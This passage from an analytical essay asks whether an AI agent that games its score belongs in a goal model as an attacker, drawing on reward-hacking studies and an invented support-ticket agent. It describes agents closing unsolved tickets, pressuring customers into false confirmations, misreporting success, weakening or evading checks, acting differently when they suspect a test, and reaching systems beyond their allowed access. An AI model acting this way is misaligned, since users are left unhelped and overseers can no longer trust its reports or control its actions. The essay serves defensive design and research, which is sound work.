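As with saboteurs, an agent is hostile if h > 0, meaning it would accept some loss to make the goal fail. Several results are evidence against hostility in the models tested. An agent that wanted the user's software to be wrong would have no reason to flag a contradictory test for a human, yet GPT-5 and o3 mostly stopped gaming when they were able to flag one. Claude Fable 5.1 reported the problem without any incentive to do so. A model with a large h should also do damage whenever it can, but METR found that o3 gamed less than 1% of runs on METR's larger collection of software tasks.

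*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) gives the strongest reason for concern. It reports an experiment at Anthropic on what else a model learns when its training rewards it for gaming programming tasks. According to Rogero's summary, learning to game the tasks drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

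Sabotage of safety research is much closer to what an attacker does than a shortcut in a programming test is. The training had not rewarded sabotage, so the model must have generalised from gaming to something broader. But sabotage does not establish that h > 0. To show hostility, the model would have to do harm that gained it nothing, and it might sabotage a monitor to avoid being caught gaming and so protect its score.

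MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a way to weaken the effect, called inoculation prompting. When the instructions during training said that gaming was acceptable, the model still learned to game but showed less of the broader misbehaviour. It takes the same shortcuts and earns the same rewards, but a model with permission to game is following its instructions when it does so, and training therefore does not reward it for defying them.

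This links hostility to awareness. If rewarding a model for gaming leads to other misbehaviour mainly when the model has reason to see gaming as forbidden, then its representation of what people want affects how it later behaves, even if its only aim while gaming is the score. That is an inference from the result. Rogero says that the reasons the technique works are poorly understood, that it has gaps, and that Anthropic recommends it only alongside other measures.

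A direct test of hostility would give a model two ways to earn the same score, one of which defeats the user's goal, and then put the harmful way at a slight disadvantage. An agent with h = 0 will choose the honest way, while an agent that keeps choosing the harmful one accepts a loss to make the goal fail. None of the experiments described here ran this test, so hostility has not been confirmed in any model. The test would also have to rule out habit, since some of Vaid's agents cheated even when cheating rarely benefited them.

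### Models that suspect a test

The results of every experiment of this kind depend on how the model interprets its situation. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual because somebody is watching, or worse if it takes the task for a puzzle where the goal is to find the loophole. METR considers the second possibility for o3, and admits that even the prompt about Alzheimer's disease was contrived enough for the model to notice.

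In the eight settings, models very rarely said that they might be in a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues treat this rate as a lower limit on how often models suspect a test, because a model can suspect one without saying so and most companies reveal only part of their models' reasoning. They also cite an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved worse when Anthropic suppressed such suspicions. Low rates of gaming in tests, including those for Claude models, are therefore less informative than they appear.

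Changing the prompt can alter how a model interprets the task. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed to a request but refused it when they added that the user already had the dangerous knowledge involved. The added sentence more plausibly alerted GPT-4 to the danger, but their behavioural test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to supply that knowledge. An experimenter who tells a model that a shortcut no longer helps has the same problem, because the message also reveals that somebody is looking for shortcuts.

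Records of ordinary use avoid much of this difficulty. Transluce, an organisation that studies AI behaviour, examined real coding sessions for cases where agents misrepresented whether a task had succeeded or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that both were common in one collection of sessions, and that nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. These agents were working for users, so suspicion that they were being tested probably does not explain most of what they did. But the sessions contain no comparison conditions, so they cannot show whether an agent that misreported its success would have stopped if honesty had been rewarded equally.

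## Whether to model a gaming agent as an attacker in its own goal model

Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle customer support tickets and scores it on how many it closes. The analyst who writes the goal model doesn't know whether the agent will game this score, or why it would, but still has to decide how to represent the agent. The analyst could leave attackers out and look for gaps in the goal refinement, treat the agent as an insider that wants a high score, or give the agent its own anti-goal that customers go unhelped.

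Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these options, so the example, argument and comparison here are original reasoning. The named sources support only individual steps.

### The support agent

Each statement in the goal model describes a ticket one day after a customer opened it:

G: Reported ⇒ Solved

R: Reported ⇒ Closed

D: Closed ⇒ Solved

G is the company's goal that customers get their problems solved. R is the agent's requirement, and D is the hypothesis that a closed ticket means a solved problem. The obstacle is

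O: for at least one ticket, Reported ∧ Closed ∧ ¬Solved

As in the online exam, O defeats G and contradicts D but is compatible with R.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, includes a real counterpart to this case. An agent's owner measured how quickly it resolved support tickets, and it learned to mark tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were gone. This is one user's account, and such failures made up only 1.9% of those in the study, but users can report only the shortcuts they notice.

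The invented agent can answer customers, issue small refunds, close tickets, split a ticket that covers several problems, edit the help pages and flag customers as suspected fraudsters. The company receives 1,000 tickets a day, and the agent cannot solve 200 of them.

### The argument for giving the agent anti-goals

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An anti-model is a tool for finding weaknesses, so the analyst needs no proof of malice.
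2. An agent that optimises a score searches for gaps, as an attacker does.
3. The agent monitors and controls parts of the system, so it can use the gaps it finds.
4. Therefore, giving the agent anti-goals should expose obstacles that ordinary analysis misses or rates as unlikely.

Existing practice supports the premise about malice. In the bank example, van Lamsweerde counted the bank's own quality assurance team among the possible attackers. Krentsel and colleagues recommend treating code written by AI agents as possibly compromised, and say that this does not presume malice. They want reviewers to search for programs that satisfy the written requirements but defeat the stakeholders' intent, which is close to what an anti-model of the coding agent would do. But these examples support only the search for weaknesses. Before the company pays for a defence, it also needs some idea of how likely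 the attack is, which depends on whether anyone would carry it out.

A gaming agent's search only partly resembles an attacker's. Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* argues that powerful optimisation produces many of the same failures as an intelligent adversary does in cryptography. Ordinary engineers need to find one design that works, whereas security engineers need a design that withstands every attack. An optimising agent puts its designers in a similar position to security engineers because it can find actions they overlooked. But an attacker looks for any action that leaves customers unhelped, while an optimiser looks for actions that raise its score and leaves customers unhelped only when an action does both. Either might close an unsolved ticket. Only the attacker has a reason to give a wrong answer when the right one takes no more effort, because this doesn't raise the score. The optimiser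 might also split one ticket into three, which raises the score without leaving customers unhelped.

The premise about capabilities is the easiest to defend, because the support agent's job gives it powers that an outsider would have to steal. An agent may also have powers that its designers don't know about. Krentsel and colleagues describe three evaluation runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which Claude models reached the internet through a configuration error and entered the live systems of three organisations. The models were told they had no internet access, and they treated the systems as part of the exercise. The analyst should therefore list what the agent can actually do, which may be more than the goal model allows.

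The conclusion is too strong if it means that only an anti-model can reveal O, because an analyst can also find O by questioning D, without imagining an attacker. The anti-model changes the estimate of how likely O is. Suppose that human staff close 2% of tickets by mistake. An analyst who expects the same from the agent predicts that it will close 20 unsolved tickets a day, but an agent that closes every ticket it cannot solve will close 200.

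### If the only motive is the score

The analyst found higher anti-goals by asking why the bank thief wanted a PIN. If the analyst asks why the support agent wants a customer's problem to stay unsolved, there may be no answer, because the agent closes the ticket to raise a score that the company chose.

This is a good reason not to put "customers go unhelped" in the agent's goal tree without further evidence. "Ticket closed" is a means to the score, but the agent would lose nothing if the customer's problem solved itself. The unsolved problem is therefore a side effect, like the damage from Morris's worm, rather than a means or an end.

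The question is still worth asking, because the analyst can then ask how else the agent could raise its score. Some of the answers, such as splitting tickets, would never come from negating G.

Knowing the motive also helps with defence. According to Liu and colleagues, a successful attack needs a motive, a vulnerability and the capability to exploit it, so defenders should look for ways to counteract these factors. Because the company wrote the support agent's score, it can change the agent's motive by rewriting it, whereas a bank can do little about a thief's wish for money.

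### When the same agent has two roles

The goal model relies on the support agent to meet R. If the agent is also an attacker, the analyst cannot count on it for R or for anything else. R and D still entail G, but this no longer gives the company a reason to expect G.

The double role also makes it harder to distinguish anti-requirements, which the attacker carries out, from vulnerabilities, which belong to the attacked software. The support agent is both the attacker and part of the attacked software, so "closes a ticket without checking the solution" fits both definitions. Van Lamsweerde's method avoids the problem by placing attackers in the environment, and his 2004 paper leaves open how to model trustworthy agents.

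In *Detecting Conflicts between Functional and Security Requirements with Secure Tropos*, Massacci and Zannone (2006) separate what an actor has to do from how far others trust it. Their case is John Rusnak, a currency trader at a subsidiary of Allied Irish Bank, who used invented trades to hide losses of about $700 million. Prosecutors did not charge him with theft, but said he had gained nearly $500,000 in bonuses for profits that did not exist. He was a self-interested insider whose employer paid him according to a score he could falsify.

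The bank required its back office to confirm every trade. Massacci and Zannone represent this as distrust: the back office does not trust currency traders to confirm their own trades. But Rusnak persuaded some of the staff to skip his confirmations, partly because they would have had to call Asian banks in the middle of the night. A second model describes individuals instead of roles, so in it the back office trusts Rusnak to confirm his own trades. When Massacci and Zannone combined the models, Rusnak was both trusted and distrusted for the same goal, and this contradiction revealed the weakness. They already knew about the fraud, so the case does not show that the bank would have discovered it in time.

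They also distinguish trusting an actor to be capable of a task from trusting it not to misuse a permission. The company can trust the support agent to solve most tickets without trusting it with the power to close them. It would then refine G differently:

R2: The ticketing program closes a ticket only when the customer confirms the solution.

E: Staff take over every ticket that is still open after 12 hours and solve it within the day.

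D2: Confirmed ⇒ Solved

These three statements entail G whatever the agent does. The refinement of G no longer needs a requirement that the agent suggest solutions, which belongs under another goal, such as keeping staff costs low. Staff have to deal with 200 tickets a day if the agent works well and 1,000 if it does nothing. If the company cuts its staff to fit a workload of 200, it depends on the agent again, because E would fail without the agent's help.

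Modelling roles separately from individuals also helps with AI agents because the company could put a different AI model in the support agent's role every few months. The role's requirement would still apply after each replacement, but the analyst would have to reconsider the evidence about gaming, which is specific to each AI model.

### Guarding a flawed requirement

An analyst who thinks of the agent as an attacker may build defences around the score instead of correcting it. The company could check closed tickets, restrict refunds and monitor the agent's messages while still rewarding it for closing tickets, but each defence would give the agent something new to get around.

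LessWrong's *Non-Adversarial Principle*, a proposed rule for designing advanced AI, is a general version of this objection. If designers do not want an AI to use the internet, they should first ask how to build one that would not try, and disconnect it only as a fallback. Under the principle, a program that searches for ways to outwit its designers is a design failure even if it finds none.

Rusnak's case shows that looking for untrustworthy actors can miss a bad requirement. The bank's middle office calculated the risk of his trading from the trades he had entered rather than those the back office had confirmed, so his invented trades made the risk look smaller. Massacci and Zannone's analysis did not reveal this weakness because it was part of the requirements. They suggest that a model of the industry's code of practice might have exposed it.

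The objection is mainly about the order of work. An anti-model can lead to a repair, since one of van Lamsweerde's countermeasures is to remove the vulnerability. Krentsel and colleagues similarly want developers to respond to a failure by revising the requirements, assumptions or tests that allowed it, not just patching the program. The company should therefore correct the score first.

It will still need some defences, because the new score may have gaps too. Dharna and colleagues advise developers not to trust a newly designed objective even after extensive experiments. Some gaps appear only in use. For example, Krentsel and colleagues note that a company might realise it needs human approval only after an agent processes its first four-figure refund. The *Non-Adversarial Principle* allows for such defences and compares them to the containment shell of a nuclear power plant, which engineers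 build although they don't intend the core to melt.

### Published goal models of AI agents

Nobody appears to have published an anti-model of an AI agent that refines the agent's own anti-goals until it reaches vulnerabilities. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) come closest in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, which uses KAOS to model AI agents in elderly care and driving. In one step, designers hold workshops where they take an "anti-goal and obstacle-based perspective" and ask how the system could do its job but still fail ethically or safely. Asking that question would lead an analyst directly to O.

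The two obstacles in their goal model are a sensor that fails without warning and a user who loses trust in the agent. Neither is an attacker's goal, so this is obstacle analysis under another name. Their main countermeasure is an index of regret, which rises when the agent keeps interrupting someone who responds slowly, refuses or gives up. A human takes over when the index exceeds a critical value.

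In simulations by Almohammadi and colleagues, the method almost eliminated silent failures. They also applied it to records of seven language models in 208 scenarios with harmful tasks, where it improved refusals only for the two models that already refused more than 80% of the time. They conclude that the method amplifies a model's safety training but cannot replace it, so it may offer little protection against an agent that games its task.

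*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) gives an i* model of an AI agent, its user, its operator and the providers of its language model and tools. This model would be a convenient starting point for Liu and colleagues' method. A suspicious analyst would first examine the operator's dependencies on the agent system for security, monitoring and compliance.

Some researchers doubt that the older methods suit language models. According to *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026), KAOS and Tropos assume rational agents that pursue explicit goals through deliberate plans, whereas prompts and tool descriptions shape what a language model does. *4D-ARE* (2026) adds that goal-oriented methods assume consistent behaviour and treat obstacles as exceptions. Inconsistency is a serious problem for requirements, because an agent that usually meets R does not meet R. It matters less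 for anti-goals, because an agent that closes one unsolved ticket in ten still defeats G.

There is little evidence on how analysts handle these problems in practice. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* found no earlier empirical study of requirements engineering for such systems.

### Three models of the support agent

#### No attacker

The analyst negates G and asks what must be true for a problem to be solved. Someone must understand the problem, an answer must reach the customer, and the answer must work. This gives three obstacles, and the ticket can be closed despite any of them: the agent misreads the ticket, its reply lands in a spam folder, or its instructions are out of date.

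Bennaceur and colleagues distinguish three kinds of repair, all of which apply here. The company can improve the implementation, for instance by updating the help pages the agent uses. It can change the requirement so that tickets stay open until customers confirm the solution. It can also narrow its domain assumptions, perhaps by limiting the agent to billing questions, where a closed ticket is more likely to mean a solved problem.

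If the company asks customers to confirm solutions, the model depends on D2, the hypothesis that a confirmed solution is a real one. The agent writes the messages customers reply to, so it could influence what they confirm. An analyst with no attacker in mind would overlook this and expect few exceptions to D2, since customers have little reason to confirm something false.

#### A self-interested insider

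The analyst starts from the agent's score and asks how the agent could raise it. Each branch below is an alternative:

```
High count of closed tickets
├─ Solve the problem and close the ticket
├─ Close the ticket without solving the problem
│    ├─ Close it without asking the customer
│    └─ Get the customer to confirm anyway
└─ Create more tickets that are easy to close
     ├─ Split one ticket into several
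     └─ Leave a confusing help page uncorrected
```

The confirmation branch comes from regressing "ticket closed" through R2, on the assumption that the program closes every ticket a customer confirms. The agent then needs only the confirmation, which it could get by telling customers that a specialist can look at their problem only after they confirm, or by offering them a refund.

Scoring the agent on customer satisfaction might not prevent this, because refunds could raise satisfaction too. *EAIR* (2026) tests for this kind of gaming with six AI agents and a simulated customer who opens five tickets over 12 days. The customer's satisfaction depends only on how much money the agents pay. Real customers care about more than money, but some would probably give a better rating after a refund.

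A better score would count problems instead of tickets, and only if the customer did not report the same problem again within a week. The company could also change what the agent gains from a shortcut. Suppose that staff check 5% of closed tickets. If the agent closes an unsolved ticket, it earns one point when nobody checks and loses F points when somebody does, so its expected gain is

0.95 − 0.05F

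If the agent earns nothing for handing the ticket to staff, it scores better by closing the ticket until the penalty reaches 19 points. If a handover earns half a point, a penalty of 9 points is enough to remove that advantage. This agrees with the finding that some models game their tasks less when they have permission to give up. The half point could also encourage the agent to hand over difficult tickets that it could have solved, so the company would need to check handovers too.

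The insider model leaves out both harm that does not raise the score and accidents, such as a reply going to a spam folder.

#### A full attacker

The analyst now assumes that the agent wants customers to go unhelped and looks for every way the agent could achieve this, including ways that would make it lose points. Suppose the company has a requirement that nobody answers tickets from suspected fraudsters. Regressing "ticket unanswered" through this requirement gives "customer flagged as a fraudster", which the agent can bring about by itself. The agent could also put wrong instructions on the help pages, which would harm customers who never open a ticket.

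A patient attacker would keep its score high so that the company continued to use it, but fail customers when they most needed help, such as during an outage. It would also try to recognise the tickets that staff check. If it failed one customer a day, staff who checked a random 5% of tickets would take 20 days on average to find the first case, and would probably think it was a mistake.

Van Lamsweerde's countermeasures suggest several defences:

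- Defuse the threat by removing the agent's power to flag customers and edit help pages.
- Protect the vulnerability by hiding which tickets staff will check.
- Substitute another agent, so that a person or a separate program decides whether to close a ticket.

The attacker model gives the company no reason to change the score, because this attacker values the score only as a way to stay in use. An analyst who used only this model would also miss ticket splitting, which misleads the company but doesn't stop any customer from getting help.

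| | No attacker | Self-interested insider | Full attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's goal | Not modelled | A high count of closed tickets | Customers go unhelped |
| Obstacles found | Misread tickets, lost replies, outdated answers | Unsolved tickets closed, false confirmations, split tickets | False fraud flags, wrong help pages, failures timed for an outage |
| Obstacles missed | Customers persuaded to confirm | Accidents, and harm that earns nothing | Accidents, and split tickets |
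| Countermeasures | Repair the agent, requirement or assumptions | Change the score, reward handovers, penalise false closures | Remove powers, hide checks, use an independent checker |

An analyst could reasonably look for obstacles with all three models, since building a detailed anti-model can take less than a day. The countermeasures differ much more in cost. If 1,000 tickets are closed each day and each takes three minutes to check, checking 5% of them takes staff two and a half hours a day, and checking all of them takes 50 hours. The company therefore needs evidence mainly to decide which countermeasures to pay for.

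### What evidence would justify a change of model

The company needs evidence that the score influences the agent's shortcuts before it moves from the model with no attacker to the insider model. It could exclude a random half of the tickets from the score and tell the agent which ones. If the agent closed 15% of the scored tickets without solving them, but only 3% of the others, mistakes would be a poor explanation. Equal rates would point to mistakes or habit. However, telling the agent which tickets are scored might make it suspect a test.

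It would also help to know whether the agent recognises what it is doing. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents put performance targets ahead of ethical, legal or safety constraints. Some leading models recognised that they were violating a constraint and continued anyway. Clearer instructions would probably not be enough for such an agent. Another sign would be if the company closed one gap and the agent moved to another shortcut that raised its score.

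The company does not need this evidence if it selects for the score. For example, if it retrains the agent every week on the conversations that led to the most closed tickets, the training favours shortcuts whether or not the agent understands them. The insider model is then appropriate from the start.

Moving to the attacker model requires evidence that the agent would give up some of its score to leave customers unhelped. To test for this, the company could choose 200 tickets the agent can solve, and offer one point for solving each and 0.9 for closing it unsolved, with the same effort either way. If the agent makes mistakes on 3% of such tickets, it should leave about six unsolved by mistake, and the probability of 20 or more is about three in a million.

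A habit of taking shortcuts could still explain such a result. To check, the company could add tickets whose problems have already disappeared and tell the agent so. A saboteur would have no reason to take the lower score on these tickets, because the customers no longer need help, but an agent acting from habit probably still would.

A full anti-model is sometimes justified without any claim about the agent's motives. A customer could hide instructions in a ticket, and an agent that followed them could harm other customers. The anti-goal would then belong to the customer who wrote the instructions, and the agent would be one of that customer's capabilities. The company can test for this weakness by planting harmless instructions in tickets.

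High stakes can also justify the attacker model as a precaution. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) lists possible threats from AI agents inside a company and treats them as an attacker's objectives, although it does not expect the agents to be as hostile as possible.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives a more general reason for suspicion. It describes an "agentic insider threat", an agent that learned subtly wrong goals in training, and claims that no test before deployment can detect one. This claim follows from the survey's definition, under which such an agent behaves correctly when evaluated. If the possibility of such an agent were enough to justify the attacker model, the company would have to model every agent as an attacker, and no test result could justify a less suspicious model.

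The damage an agent could do is a more practical guide to whether to model it as an attacker. If the support agent can only suggest answers, the worst it can do is mislead customers, who can still phone the company. If it can also delete their accounts, the company should either model it as an attacker, even without evidence that it is hostile, or remove its permission to delete accounts.
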